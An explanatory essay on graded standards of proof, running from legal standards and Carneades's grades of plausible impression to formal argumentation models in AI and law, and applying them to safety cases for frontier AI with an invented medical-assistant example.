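# Graded standards of proof in argumentation and in AI safety cases

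## Standards of proof, defeasible arguments and safety cases

A standard of proof is the strength of support that a conclusion must have before anyone may accept it. Courts apply several standards, so a civil court and a criminal court can hear the same evidence about the same act and reach opposite verdicts without either being wrong, because the criminal court requires stronger proof. Long before these courts existed, in the second century BC, the Greek philosopher Carneades graded the impressions on which people act. In recent decades, researchers in AI and law, a field that builds formal models of legal reasoning, have given the courts' standards exact definitions. Engineers face the same problem when they decide how strong the case for a machine's safety must be before the machine goes into service, and developers of AI systems have begun to face it too.

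### Accepting and believing

Accepting a conclusion differs from believing it. Belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to a feeling of certainty, and people mostly don't choose their beliefs, whereas acceptance is an all-or-nothing decision. Gilbert and Pilchman's *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* sets out the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's definitions of the two. Cohen took belief to be a disposition to feel that something is true when one attends to it. Accepting something, for him, means adopting a policy of relying on it as a premise for one's decisions and further reasoning in a given setting, which a person can do without feeling that it is true. McKaughan and Elliott (2015) add that the policy extends to whatever the person concedes to follow from the premise.

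A juror may therefore feel nearly sure that the defendant is guilty and still vote to acquit, because the evidence heard in court falls short of the standard. The standard governs what she may treat as settled when she votes, however sure she feels.

Cohen also held that organisations accept things but do not believe them, since an organisation has no feelings. Gilbert and Pilchman doubt this because Cohen based his account of belief on individual human beings, and it may not apply to groups. Their doubt concerns belief, not acceptance. A standard of proof requires only that a jury, a regulator or a review board adopt a premise and act on it, which it can do whatever its members privately feel.

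How strong the support for a claim must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compared two hypotheses: that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. Anyone would want much better evidence for the first. Rudner argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Statisticians make this decision explicitly when they choose a significance level. Rudner read the usual 5 per cent level as a willingness to be wrong one time in twenty, and he quoted a contemporary textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

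Rudner foresaw the objection that a scientist could simply report how probable the hypothesis is and leave others to accept or reject it. He answered that to report a probability is already to accept a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. This answer is weaker than it looks, since a person can hold a degree of confidence, and act on it, without first accepting a second hypothesis about what the degree is. But even if scientists only report probabilities, someone else must still decide whether to accept the hypothesis. A court has to convict or acquit and a regulator has to license or refuse, so neither can fulfill its duty by only reporting a probability.

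### The four legal standards

One American case put three standards in competition. A mother in Texas petitioned to have her son committed indefinitely to a state mental hospital. The trial judge told the jury to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", the son's lawyers wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the Texas Supreme Court held that a bare preponderance would have been enough. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court chose the middle course. A standard of proof, it explained, tells whoever finds the facts how confident to be before reaching a conclusion, and it also divides the risk of error between the parties. Common-law courts know a fourth and lower standard, which *Addington* had no need to discuss. In ordinary words, from the lowest to the highest, the four are:

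- Scintilla of evidence: there is some evidence for the claim, however slight. This is enough to get a point considered, and seldom enough to win it.
- Preponderance of the evidence: the support for the claim outweighs the support against it, by however little. Courts use it in ordinary disputes about money, where the two sides share the risk of error about equally.
- Clear and convincing evidence: the support is strong in itself and outweighs the opposition by a good margin. American courts have asked for it in cases of fraud, deportation and loss of citizenship, and since *Addington* in cases of involuntary commitment.
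- Beyond reasonable doubt: the support is at least clear and convincing, and what remains against the claim is too slight to count as a reasonable doubt. Courts require it for a criminal conviction.

The Court chose the middle standard for two reasons. The first is the one Rudner had described. A person whom the state wrongly confines loses far more than the state loses by wrongly letting someone go, so the two should not share the risk of error equally, and preponderance is too low. The second is the difficulty of proof. Psychiatric diagnosis is uncertain, and the Court doubted that a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone is both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. A standard that nobody can meet would keep treatment from people who need it. On the Court's account, even the criminal standard is a compromise between protecting the accused and what it is possible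 to prove. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court had described that standard as a means of reducing the risk of mistaken convictions rather than eliminating it.

It is unclear how much the wording affects verdicts. The justices admitted in *Addington* that they had no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the three formulas. They guessed that jurors understand the difference between preponderance and reasonable doubt better than they understand where the middle standard lies.

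A standard of proof is the amount of support a claim needs, and a burden of proof is a party's duty to supply it. A party with the burden of persuasion must meet the standard by the end of the proceeding or lose the point. The burden of production is lighter and requires only enough evidence for the point to be considered. In *Addington* the state bore the burden of persuasion throughout, and the parties disputed only the standard. Lawyers often confuse burdens with standards, and the Court itself wrote of "increasing the burden of proof" when it meant requiring the same party to meet a higher standard.

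### Arguments that further information can overturn

The support that a standard measures comes from arguments, and most arguments in a courtroom or a safety review are defeasible. A defeasible argument gives a reason for its conclusion, but further information can overturn that conclusion even when all the premises are true. This cannot happen with a deductive argument, because anyone who denies its conclusion must also deny a premise. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock gives the example of someone who has seen a number of swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. When she learns of a black swan in Australia, she has to give up her conclusion, although it is still true that all the swans she had seen before were white.

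H. L. A. Hart took the word "defeasible" from the law and introduced it into legal philosophy in 1948, and Roderick Chisholm brought it into the theory of knowledge in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts that Stephen Toulmin built on Hart's observations in his theory of argument. Around 1980, AI researchers who did not know this literature developed the same idea and called it nonmonotonic logic.

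Further information can overturn an argument either by removing the reason for its conclusion or by giving a reason to think the conclusion false. In Pollock's standard example, a person sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red. Then she learns that a red light is shining on it, and that red light can make things look red when they are not. She no longer has a reason to think the object is red, but she has no reason to think it is some other colour either, because red objects also look red in red light. If a friend had examined the object in daylight and reported that it was green, she would have a reason to think her conclusion false.

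The friend's report is a rebuttal, an argument for the opposite conclusion. The red light is an undercutter, a reason to think that the argument's premises do not support its conclusion in this case. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) defines both terms for a case where P is a defeasible reason for Q. A rebuttal is any reason for denying Q. An undercutter is any reason for denying that P would not be true unless Q were true, which Pollock shortens to any reason for believing that P does not guarantee Q. If P is "the object looks red" and Q is "the object is red", the red light is a reason to believe that, in this case, the object's looking red does not guarantee that it is red.

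Walton, Tindale and Gordon (2014), in *Applying Recent Argumentation Methods to Some Ancient Examples of Plausible Reasoning*, write the example out as two arguments. In the first, the object looks red, and things that look red normally are red, so the object is red. In the second, a red light is shining on the object, and such a light can make an object look red when it is not, so the first argument does not apply. The second argument does not establish what colour the object is. Walton and colleagues also offer a simpler reading, in which the red light is an exception to a generalisation that still holds in most cases. The Carneades system, a formal model of argument by Gordon, Prakken and Walton, likewise treats undercutters as exceptions, each attached to a particular argument.

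The distinction between rebutting and undercutting matters when someone weighs the two sides, because a rebuttal adds an argument to the opposing side and leaves the original in place, while an undercutter only removes the original. Rebuttal also works in both directions. In another of Pollock's examples, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and his report and the argument from the white swans count against each other. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts the report, and nothing in the report counts against Simon. Once the report is undercut, the argument from the white swans stands again.

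Pollock distinguishes constructing an argument from accepting its conclusion. He holds that a person should believe the conclusions of arguments that survive every attack. But he also assigns strengths to arguments. On his account, an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise or step, and a counter-argument too weak to overturn a conclusion may still lower the support for it. Once support comes in degrees, acceptance can depend on more than survival, and a standard of proof has to set how much support is enough.

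### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its top claim is about the system as a whole. Sub-claims support the top claim and, if they are all true, together establish it. Evidence such as test results, analyses and reports by outside experts supports the sub-claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the safety case holds. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems.) In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is that the system has a probability below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the system could not do such harm even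 if it tried, and each sub-claim is that the system stays below a set limit for one dangerous capability.

Evidence supports a claim only when someone explains why it does. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published AI safety argument because it attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. An undercutter would attack this missing step, which readers cannot test unless it is stated.

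The developer usually writes the safety case. A reviewer, preferably independent of the developer, then examines it before it goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. All of them assume that the system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise, so in legal terms the developer bears the burden of persuasion.

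According to Feakins and colleagues, safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. They spread as accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules, which gave developers little reason to examine a system's safety comprehensively. The defence, aerospace and self-driving car industries later adopted them, and proposals for frontier AI have multiplied since 2024. Feakins and colleagues object that these proposals concentrate on release, whereas engineers in the older industries start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system.

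The British Ministry of Defence asks that a safety case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Writers on AI have largely adopted its definition, which does not specify how compelling the case must be. Buhl and colleagues want developers to state how confident they are in each claim. This helps a reviewer, but she still has no threshold for accepting the claim, which a court would set by naming a standard of proof.

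### An invented example

The following example is invented. A developer has built M, a medical assistant that answers patients' questions, with a filter meant to block dangerous answers. A review board must decide whether to accept this claim:

- S: "As deployed, assistant M gives dangerous medication advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations."

The developer offers two arguments for S, and a member of the board offers one against it:

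- a1, for S: 30,000 test conversations produced no dangerous answer.
- a2, for S: clinicians spent 200 hours trying to provoke a dangerous answer and failed.
- c1, against S: an earlier model with the same filter gave dangerous answers in use.

The board also has two possible exceptions to consider:

- e1, to a1: the test conversations are unlike real ones.
- e2, to a2: the clinicians did not know how patients phrase such questions.

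S is the top claim of a very small safety case, and the words "as deployed" fix its scope. The evidence consists of the records of the test conversations and the clinicians' sessions. The board is the audience, which in argumentation theory means whoever judges the arguments and gives them weight.

All three arguments are defeasible. The argument c1 is a rebuttal because it gives a reason to think S is false, though M is a different model from its predecessor and c1 omits how often the predecessor went wrong. The exceptions e1 and e2 are undercutters, like the red light. If the test conversations are unlike real ones, the 30,000 clean results are weak evidence of how M will behave with patients, but they are not evidence that M is dangerous. Exception e1 undercuts only the argument from the test conversations, and e2 undercuts only the argument from the clinicians' 200 hours. Nobody has yet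 shown that either exception holds. Whether the developer must rule them out or the board must first find grounds for them depends on who bears the burden of proof. If both held, the board would be left with c1 and no argument for S.

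## Carneades's three grades of plausible impression

Carneades (214–129/8 BC) headed the Academy, Plato's school in Athens, and developed his grades during a long dispute with the rival Stoics. He left no writings on philosophy. His student Clitomachus reportedly filled 400 books with his teaching, all now lost, yet said he could never tell what Carneades believed. Most of what survives comes from two later writers, Cicero and Sextus Empiricus. Cicero had studied under Philo, a later head of the Academy. Sextus, whose accounts are in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* and *Against the Logicians*, belonged to a competing school of sceptics and may have made the Academics sound more sure of themselves than they were.

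### The quarrel with the Stoics

Both schools argued about impressions, the ways things appear to a person's senses or mind. The Stoics held that some impressions, which they called cognitive impressions, guarantee their own truth. Such an impression comes from something real, matches it exactly, and is of a kind that could not have come from anything unreal. The Stoics' ideal wise person assents only to what she grasps in this way, and so never makes a mistake.

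*The main primary Sources for Academic and Pyrrhonian Skepticism*, a collection of translated texts, includes Cicero's story about the last part of the definition. Cicero imagined Arcesilaus, an earlier head of the Academy, questioning Zeno, the founder of Stoicism. Zeno first defined the impression only as coming from a real thing and matching it. Arcesilaus asked what would happen if a true impression were just like a false one, and Zeno saw that his definition had to rule this out. Arcesilaus agreed that the addition was good, then set out to show that no impression satisfied it.

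Obdrzalek (2006), in *Living in Doubt*, sets out the Academics' argument in five steps:

1. Some impressions are true and some are false.
2. No false impression is cognitive.
3. For every true impression, there could be a false one that looks exactly the same.
4. If two impressions look exactly the same, it cannot be that one is cognitive and the other is not.
5. Therefore no impression is cognitive.

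The Stoics disputed the third step, and the Academics defended it with the examples of identical twins, eggs, dreams and madness. Someone who mistakes a man for his twin may see him as clearly as she has ever seen anyone, and a dreamer may have no doubt about what he sees.

If the argument succeeds, then by the Stoics' own rule the wise person must withhold assent from everything. The Stoics replied that nobody could live that way. Without cognitive impressions, they said, people would have no standard for deciding what to do, and without assent they could not act at all.

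Carneades offered a standard that does not require the guarantee. An impression is true or false depending on its object, but it also seems true or false to the person who has it, and Carneades based his standard on how it seems. An impression that seems true is plausible (in Greek, *pithanē*), and one that seems vividly true is good enough to act on. Some plausible impressions are false, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism*, Carneades apparently thought that this happens rarely and that people run their lives by what holds for the most part. He argued that a person can follow a plausible impression without the unshakable commitment that the Stoics meant by assent. In an example that Cicero preserved, a wise man boards a ship for a four-mile voyage in good weather, with a reliable crew and helmsman. He does not know that he will arrive, but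 he finds it plausible and plans accordingly.

### The grades and their examples

A person can have more or less reason to trust a plausible impression, and Carneades distinguished three grades. In the order of *Against the Logicians* they are:

- the plausible impression, which seems true;
- the plausible and uncontradicted impression, which also conflicts with none of the person's other impressions;
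- the plausible, uncontradicted and tested impression, which has also survived a deliberate examination of the conditions in which it arose.

Walton and colleagues paraphrase a passage in which Sextus illustrates the second grade with a physician. A physician who finds a fast pulse or a high temperature looks for other symptoms of fever, such as soreness to the touch and thirst, before diagnosing it. By looking for symptoms that agree with the diagnosis, he applies a stricter test than the definition of the second grade, under which an impression is uncontradicted if nothing conflicts with it.

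In the rope example, a man enters an unlit room, takes a coiled rope for a snake, and jumps over it. At this point he has only a plausible impression. He turns back, sees that the thing has not moved, and begins to think it isn't a snake. Then he reflects that snakes also lie still when numbed by winter cold, which undercuts his argument from the thing's stillness. So he prods the coil with a stick, and only then assents to the modest claim that it is false that the object is a snake.

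At the top grade, the person examines everything that could have distorted the impression. Obdrzalek counts nine tests in *Against the Logicians*. They cover the object (its size and distance), the surroundings (whether the air is clear) and the observer (whether his eyesight is good). Carneades compared this to how citizens cross-examine candidates for public office. At this grade the person is looking for undercutters, such as poor light or weak eyesight, whereas the second grade mostly excludes rebuttals.

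An impression that passes every test can still be false, and Carneades never claimed otherwise. In the rope example, a snake stiff enough with cold might not react to a stick either. More tests reduce the risk of a mistake but never remove it, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) calls the theory an early instance of fallibilism, the view that a well-founded belief can still be wrong.

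### The two orders in Sextus

*Outlines of Pyrrhonism* ranks the tested impression second, below the impression that is also "irreversible", meaning that nothing else the person believes overturns it. It illustrates the first two grades with a coiled rope in a dark room. Someone who hurries in has a plausible impression that the coil is a serpent. Someone who has looked carefully at its colour, stillness and other features has a plausible and tested impression that it is a rope.

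Sextus used a myth to explain the top grade, the irreversible impression. Heracles brought the dead Alcestis back from the underworld and showed her to her husband Admetus. Admetus saw her well enough for his impression to count as plausible and tested, but it was not irreversible, because he knew that she was dead and so could not believe what he saw.

In the story the woman really is Alcestis, so Admetus rejects a true impression because it conflicts with something else he believes. Like a higher standard of proof, a higher grade protects people from accepting falsehoods but also leads them to reject some truths.

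Obdrzalek prefers the order in *Against the Logicians*, partly because the account there is more detailed and partly because the order makes better sense. An impression may agree with a person's other impressions without any effort on her part, but testing it takes work, which she does when she wants as much certainty as she can get. It is therefore natural for testing to come last. The example of Admetus shows that the other order is not absurd, since a person can observe carefully first and notice the conflict afterwards. In both works the top grade combines all three properties, so the two accounts disagree only about which property a person should secure first.

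### How much testing a matter deserves

Carneades held that the grade people need depends on how important the matter is and how much time they have. Sextus illustrated the effect of importance by comparing it to how people question witnesses, in a passage that Walton and colleagues quote. In a small matter people question one witness, and in a larger one several. When the matter is more important still, they cross-question each witness about what the others have said. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only the top grade is enough for questions that bear on a person's happiness.

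The two conditions can conflict. In another of Sextus's examples, a man running from his enemies comes to a ditch and assumes that more of them are hiding in it. His life is at stake, which calls for the top grade, but he has no time to investigate and has to act on the bare impression. This is sensible because he loses only a little time if he avoids an empty ditch, but may die if he climbs into an occupied one. The man in the dark room is in the same position when he jumps over the rope. In both cases, weak support is enough for the cautious action but not for the dangerous one. "Importance" is too coarse a word for this, because what matters is how bad each possible mistake would be. Rudner's comparison of the drug and the belt buckles rests on the same consideration, which decision theorists have since turned into a formula.

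The review board judging the medical assistant M has time to investigate, and patients may come to harm if it accepts S wrongly, so on Carneades's rule it should want the top grade. The 30,000 clean test conversations make S plausible. S is not yet uncontradicted, because c1 counts against it, and the board would have to find out why the earlier model failed and whether that bears on M. To reach the top grade, the board would also have to examine how the favourable impression arose, by checking whether e1 holds for the test conversations or e2 for the clinicians.

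### Persuasive or probably true

Scholars disagree about whether Carneades, in calling an impression *pithanē*, meant that it persuades or that it is probably true. The word comes from the Greek verb for "persuade", and Cicero translated it as the Latin *probabilis*. If Carneades meant that the impression persuades, the grades describe what it takes to move people to act. A standard of proof has to do more, because juries and boards use it to decide when they are entitled to accept something.

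The first reading has dominated in recent decades, and Obdrzalek considers Michael Frede's version the most influential. Frede distinguishes making a claim, which involves thinking that something is true and that there are reasons for it, from merely having a view, which involves being left with an impression and going along with it. On his reading, Carneades's sceptic only has views. The sceptic sometimes investigates before acting, but Frede treats this as a fact of psychology. Some impressions move people only after a closer look, and people need not think that the closer look has made the impression more likely to be true. This reading keeps Carneades consistent, and a passage in Cicero supports it. There, Clitomachus says that the wise person answers "yes" or "no" according to how things appear, without assenting.

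Obdrzalek objects that the reading leaves Carneades with no answer to the Stoics. They had asked for a standard by which to conduct a life, and an account of what causes people to act doesn't provide one, since impressions cause animals to act too. It is also circular to say that people act on plausible impressions if "plausible" only means "such as to make people act". Her best argument is that if the tests have nothing to do with truth, the observer has no more reason to check the air than to dance a jig. Checking the air makes sense only for someone who thinks that an impression formed in clear air is more likely to be true.

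She also draws on Sextus's complaints about the Academics. He wrote that when they call a thing good, they are convinced that its really being good is more *pithanon* than the opposite. If the word meant only "persuasive", he would just be saying that they find persuasive what persuades them, which is not much of a criticism. In the same chapter, Sextus distinguished between a boy who believes his tutor by following him without resistance and a self-indulgent man who chooses, with strong desire, to believe whoever approves of his extravagance. He compared his own school to the boy and Carneades to the self-indulgent man. The comparison is unfriendly, but it suggests that Sextus did not think Carneades merely went along with his impressions.

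Obdrzalek concedes that the word ordinarily meant "persuasive", which counts against her reading. The historian of science Ian Hacking has also argued that Europe had no concept of probability before the seventeenth century. Obdrzalek replies that the Greeks had no theory of probability but plainly had a rough idea of it. Athenian lenders charged more interest on riskier voyages, and Aristotle remarked that it is easy to repeat a throw of the dice once or twice but impossible to do so ten thousand times.

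She raises a deeper difficulty for her own reading, which is that Carneades had to assume that plausible impressions are mostly true. By his own argument, that assumption could be false, and he could not defend it by appealing to other impressions without arguing in a circle. She thinks he had no satisfactory answer.

The argument from the tests still seems enough to settle what the grades were for, since ranking impressions by how much checking they have survived makes little sense unless checking improves the odds of being right. We probably can't know whether Carneades believed the theory himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sometimes argued that the wise person follows plausible impressions without ever assenting, and at other times that she assents while bearing in mind that she may be wrong. The first position is close to what Cohen called acceptance.

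Walton and colleagues agree that plausibility gives a reason to accept something, but they deny that it is a kind of numerical probability. They point to an old courtroom puzzle about a fight between a small man and a big man. It is plausible that the small man did not start it, since he would expect to lose. It is also plausible that the big man did not, since he would expect a court to blame him. If "plausible" meant "more likely true than false", as it does for Obdrzalek, these claims could not both be plausible. One of the men did start the fight, so the probabilities that each man started it must add up to 1 and cannot both be below one half. For Walton and colleagues, each claim is plausible relative to the evidence on its own side. That describes well how a case looks before anyone has weighed the two sides against each other, but a verdict also requires that weighing.

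### The rope in the Carneades system

The Carneades system uses the premises an audience accepts and the applicable standard of proof to determine whether a conclusion is acceptable. Walton and colleagues used it to reconstruct the rope example. Their first difficulty was that the man in the dark room has no audience. They solved this by having him play every part. He puts forward arguments, looks for objections as a devil's advocate would, and judges the result.

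They divide his reasoning into a chain of defeasible arguments:

- The object looks like a rope, so it is a rope.
- It could be a snake, a snake might bite, and jumping costs little, so he should jump over it.
- A snake would move if someone jumped over it, and this object did not move, so it is not a snake.
- It is winter, and snakes numb with cold lie still, so the previous argument fails.
- He prodded the object and it did not move. The best explanation is that it is not a snake.

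The first step is doubtful as a reading of Sextus, because in his *Outlines* the first impression is of a serpent. The second step is the most useful part of the analysis. It separates what the man has reason to believe from what he has reason to do. This explains how he can sensibly jump over something that he would not, on reflection, call a snake.

The system can represent each of these arguments and show the fourth defeating the third, but it cannot represent how the man's confidence grows. Its diagrams show all the arguments at once, whereas in the example they arrive one after another and each changes the standing of those before it. More seriously, a counter-argument that fails has no effect on the result under any standard of proof. Suppose two conclusions have equally strong arguments in their favour and no undefeated counter-arguments. One has survived several serious objections,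 and nobody has challenged the other. The system gives them the same result, while Carneades would have put the first in a higher grade.

An audience can partly make up for this by giving more weight to an argument that rests on more evidence, which may let the conclusion meet a higher standard. But then the audience has to judge how much an argument gains from the objections it has survived. Walton and colleagues concluded that the system needed two extensions, one to represent reasoning that builds up in stages and one to let confidence in a conclusion rise as the arguments against it fail. In 2014 they were still working on the second.

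## Standards set by the kind of support and the defeat of rival arguments

Carneades ranked impressions by the checks they had passed, without assigning them numbers. Several formal models in AI and law grade support similarly. In these models, the standard a conclusion meets depends on what kind of reason supports it and whether the arguments against it have failed.

### Farley and Freeman's five standards

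In *Toward Formalizing Dialectical Argumentation*, Freeman and Farley (1993) studied reasoning with knowledge that is incomplete, uncertain or inconsistent. They borrowed Toulmin's word "warrant" for the link from premises to a conclusion, and distinguished three kinds. The premises strictly imply the conclusion under a sufficient warrant, usually imply it under a default warrant, and only give some reason to believe it under an evidential warrant.

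People can apply a warrant in four ways. If the warrant is that rain makes the grass wet, the four are:

- modus ponens: it rained, so the grass is wet;
- modus tollens: the grass is not wet, so it did not rain;
- abduction: the grass is wet, so it rained;
- abductive contraposition: it did not rain, so the grass is not wet.

Abduction and abductive contraposition are fallacies in deductive logic. For example, wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because a sprinkler could have wet the grass. People still use these arguments to find some support for a claim when they have nothing better.

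In 1995 Farley and Freeman built standards of proof on this scheme, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Argumentation and Standards of Proof*, summarise. An argument is valid if it applies a sufficient warrant by modus ponens or modus tollens. It is strong if it applies a default warrant by modus ponens, and credible if it applies an evidential warrant by modus ponens. Every other combination gives a weak argument. An argument is defendable if the available data contain no rebuttal or undercutter that defeats it. From the lowest to the highest, the standards are:

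- Scintilla of evidence: there is at least one weak, defendable argument for the claim.
- Preponderance of the evidence: at least one weak, defendable argument for the claim outweighs the other side's argument.
- Dialectical validity: there is at least one credible, defendable argument for the claim, and all the opposing arguments fail.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: there is at least one strong, defendable argument for the claim, and all the opposing arguments fail.
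- Beyond doubt: there is at least one valid argument for the claim, and all the opposing arguments fail.

Freeman and Farley's 1993 example, adapted from Toulmin, concerns whether Harry is a British subject. Harry speaks English, carries a non-British passport, and shows his Bermudan working papers. The argument that he is a British subject has three steps. Anyone with a Bermudan identification number can get working papers, so Harry presumably has a number. Most English speakers with such a number were born in Bermuda, so presumably he was too. People born in Bermuda are usually British subjects, so presumably he is one.

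The opponent first looks for another explanation of the working papers and finds none. She then finds an exception for people born in Bermuda to foreign parents, but she has no evidence about Harry's parents. Finally, she argues that people with British passports are British subjects, and that Harry is therefore not one because his passport is not British. Harry's side has no reply and concedes, because it had the burden of establishing the claim without leaving it controversial.

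Freeman and Farley rate a chain of reasoning by its weakest step. The argument for the claim begins with an abduction, and the argument against it is an abductive contraposition, so both are weak by the 1995 definitions. Because neither outweighs the other, the claim fails the preponderance standard.

The result can depend on how someone classifies a warrant. Suppose the board reviewing the medical assistant M decides that a1, the argument from the 30,000 clean test conversations, rests on a default warrant, and that a2, the argument from the clinicians' 200 hours, and c1, the argument from the earlier model's failures, rest on evidential ones. Then a1 is strong and c1 only credible, so S meets the preponderance standard, but it cannot meet a higher standard while c1 is undefeated. If the board learned that someone had switched off the filter before the earlier model failed, that would undercut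 c1, and S would meet the standard of beyond reasonable doubt.

If the board had classified a1's warrant as evidential, no argument for S would have outweighed c1, and S would have failed the preponderance standard. Even without c1, S would have reached only dialectical validity. The scheme doesn't require numbers, but someone still has to decide the boundary between "usually" and "some reason".

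### Facts and choices in the Zeno system

Thomas Gordon, later one of the designers of the Carneades system, developed Zeno with Karacapilidis to help groups discuss what to do. Gordon, in *Computational Dialectics*, describes choosing among courses of action as the central task of practical problem solving. Users of Zeno raise an issue, propose options, and add arguments for and against each one (pros and cons). The strength of an argument does not come from its warrant. Instead, users state which arguments they prefer to which, and Gordon, in *The Zeno Argumentation Framework*, treats these preferences as positions that users can dispute like any other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list five standards:

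- Scintilla of evidence: the option has some pro.
- Preponderance of the evidence: its pros outweigh its cons, given the stated preferences.
- No better alternative: the preferences favour no other option over it.
- Best choice: the preferences favour it over every other option.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: it has no cons, and no alternative has a pro.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that "no better alternative" and "best choice" do not belong on the same scale as the other standards, because they concern what people value. Two boards with different priorities could reasonably disagree about whether to release M now, try it in a few clinics or wait, but their priorities do not affect whether M gives dangerous advice. A tie also matters less in a choice, because the board may take either of two equally good options. If S and its denial are equally well supported, the board may not simply pick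 one to believe or rely on.

Users can set a different standard for each issue. If a con must meet the preponderance standard and falls short, it does not count, and the option it opposed may still be established beyond reasonable doubt. Read literally, though, Zeno's highest standard does not require any argument for the option. If nobody has discussed an option or supported any of its rivals, that option would meet the highest standard but fail the lowest.

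### Dung's frameworks and the five-argument example

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a much simpler model for determining which arguments a person could accept together. It represents a dispute as points joined by arrows, where each point is an argument and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. The model does not include the content or strength of the arguments.

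A set of arguments defends an argument if each of that argument's attackers is attacked by some member of the set. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and it defends them all. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains, so it represents a consistent position extended as far as its holder can defend it. To find the grounded extension, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument they defend, and repeats until there is nothing to add. A framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, but can have several preferred extensions.

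Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate these definitions with five arguments, A to E. B attacks A. C and D attack B and each other. E is not involved in any attack. C and D might be the accounts of two witnesses who contradict both B and each other.

Nobody can accept C and D together, so there are two preferred extensions, {A, C, E} and {A, D, E}. B belongs to neither because C and D both attack it, and each is B's only possible defender against the other. The grounded extension contains only E. It excludes A because A needs either C or D to defeat B, and nothing determines which of them to accept.

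An argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to every preferred extension, and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest matching these statuses with standards of proof:

| Argument | Status | Suggested standard |
|---|---|---|
| E | in the grounded extension | beyond doubt |
| A | in every preferred extension, but not the grounded one | beyond reasonable doubt |
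| C, D | in one preferred extension each | scintilla of evidence |
| B | in no preferred extension | none |

One sentence in their paper reverses the implications between these statuses. In fact, membership of the grounded extension implies sceptical acceptance, which implies credulous acceptance. The converses fail in the example, where C is credulously but not sceptically accepted, and A is sceptically accepted but not in the grounded extension.

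The suggested match can be too strict. In *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026) imagine that Miss Scarlett denies being at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard contradicts Mr Green: Mustard says he saw her leave by a west exit at the time, and Green says he saw her leave by an east exit. Mrs White testifies that Mustard was elsewhere with her, and Professor Plum testifies that Green was elsewhere with him. But White and Plum also contradict each other, since both say they were together but they name different rooms.

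No consistent set of testimony answers both accusers, so Miss Scarlett's denial belongs to no preferred extension. On Atkinson and Bench-Capon's match, it would not meet even the scintilla of evidence standard, although nobody could consistently make both accusations. Andrews and colleagues call a position tenable if its holder can answer every consistent line of attack, using different replies for different attacks, and keep doing so as the dispute continues. Miss Scarlett's denial is tenable because she can answer Mustard with White's testimony or Green with Plum's.

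### The missing balance of probabilities

The table has no row for the balance of probabilities, the English name for the preponderance standard. To apply that standard, someone has to decide whether C or D has better support, but a Dung framework does not represent relative strength.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's first repair is to attach probabilities to the arguments. If C has probability 0.7 and D has 0.3, then {A, C, E} has probability 0.7 and {A, D, E} has 0.3. Now suppose that a new argument F attacks E, that E attacks it back, and that each has probability 0.5. There are then four preferred extensions, and multiplying the probabilities, which treats the two conflicts as independent, gives:

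- {A, C, E}: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35
- {A, C, F}: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35
- {A, D, E}: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- {A, D, F}: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

An argument's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the extensions that contain it. C gets 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7 and meets the balance of probabilities standard, while D gets 0.3 and does not. A belongs to all four extensions and gets 1.

If D's probability were 0.2 instead of 0.3, A's probability would be only 0.9. The missing 0.1 is the chance that neither C nor D is right, in which case nothing in the framework defeats B. Placing A beyond reasonable doubt therefore assumes that one of the two witnesses is telling the truth, but witnesses who contradict each other may both be wrong. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think the grounded extension, which leaves A out, is probably safer when the alternatives may not be exhaustive. They also doubt that the probabilities are normally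 known.

Their second repair ranks the sources of the arguments by credibility. An attack succeeds unless the argument under attack comes from a more credible source than the attacking argument. Suppose witness W put forward A and C, and witness V put forward B, D and E. Audiences accept A and E whichever witness they rank higher, along with C if they rank W higher or D if they rank V higher. If B came instead from a third witness whom the audience trusted more than either W or V, the audience would accept B and reject A.

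People can argue about the ranking too. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call a ranking justified if it withstands this second argument for every audience, arguable if it does so for some, and unsupported if it does so for none. They then stop requiring a single ranking for the whole case, since a witness may have seen one event clearly and another poorly. Instead, a court settles each factual conflict separately, and its version of the facts is only as secure as the least secure of these decisions.

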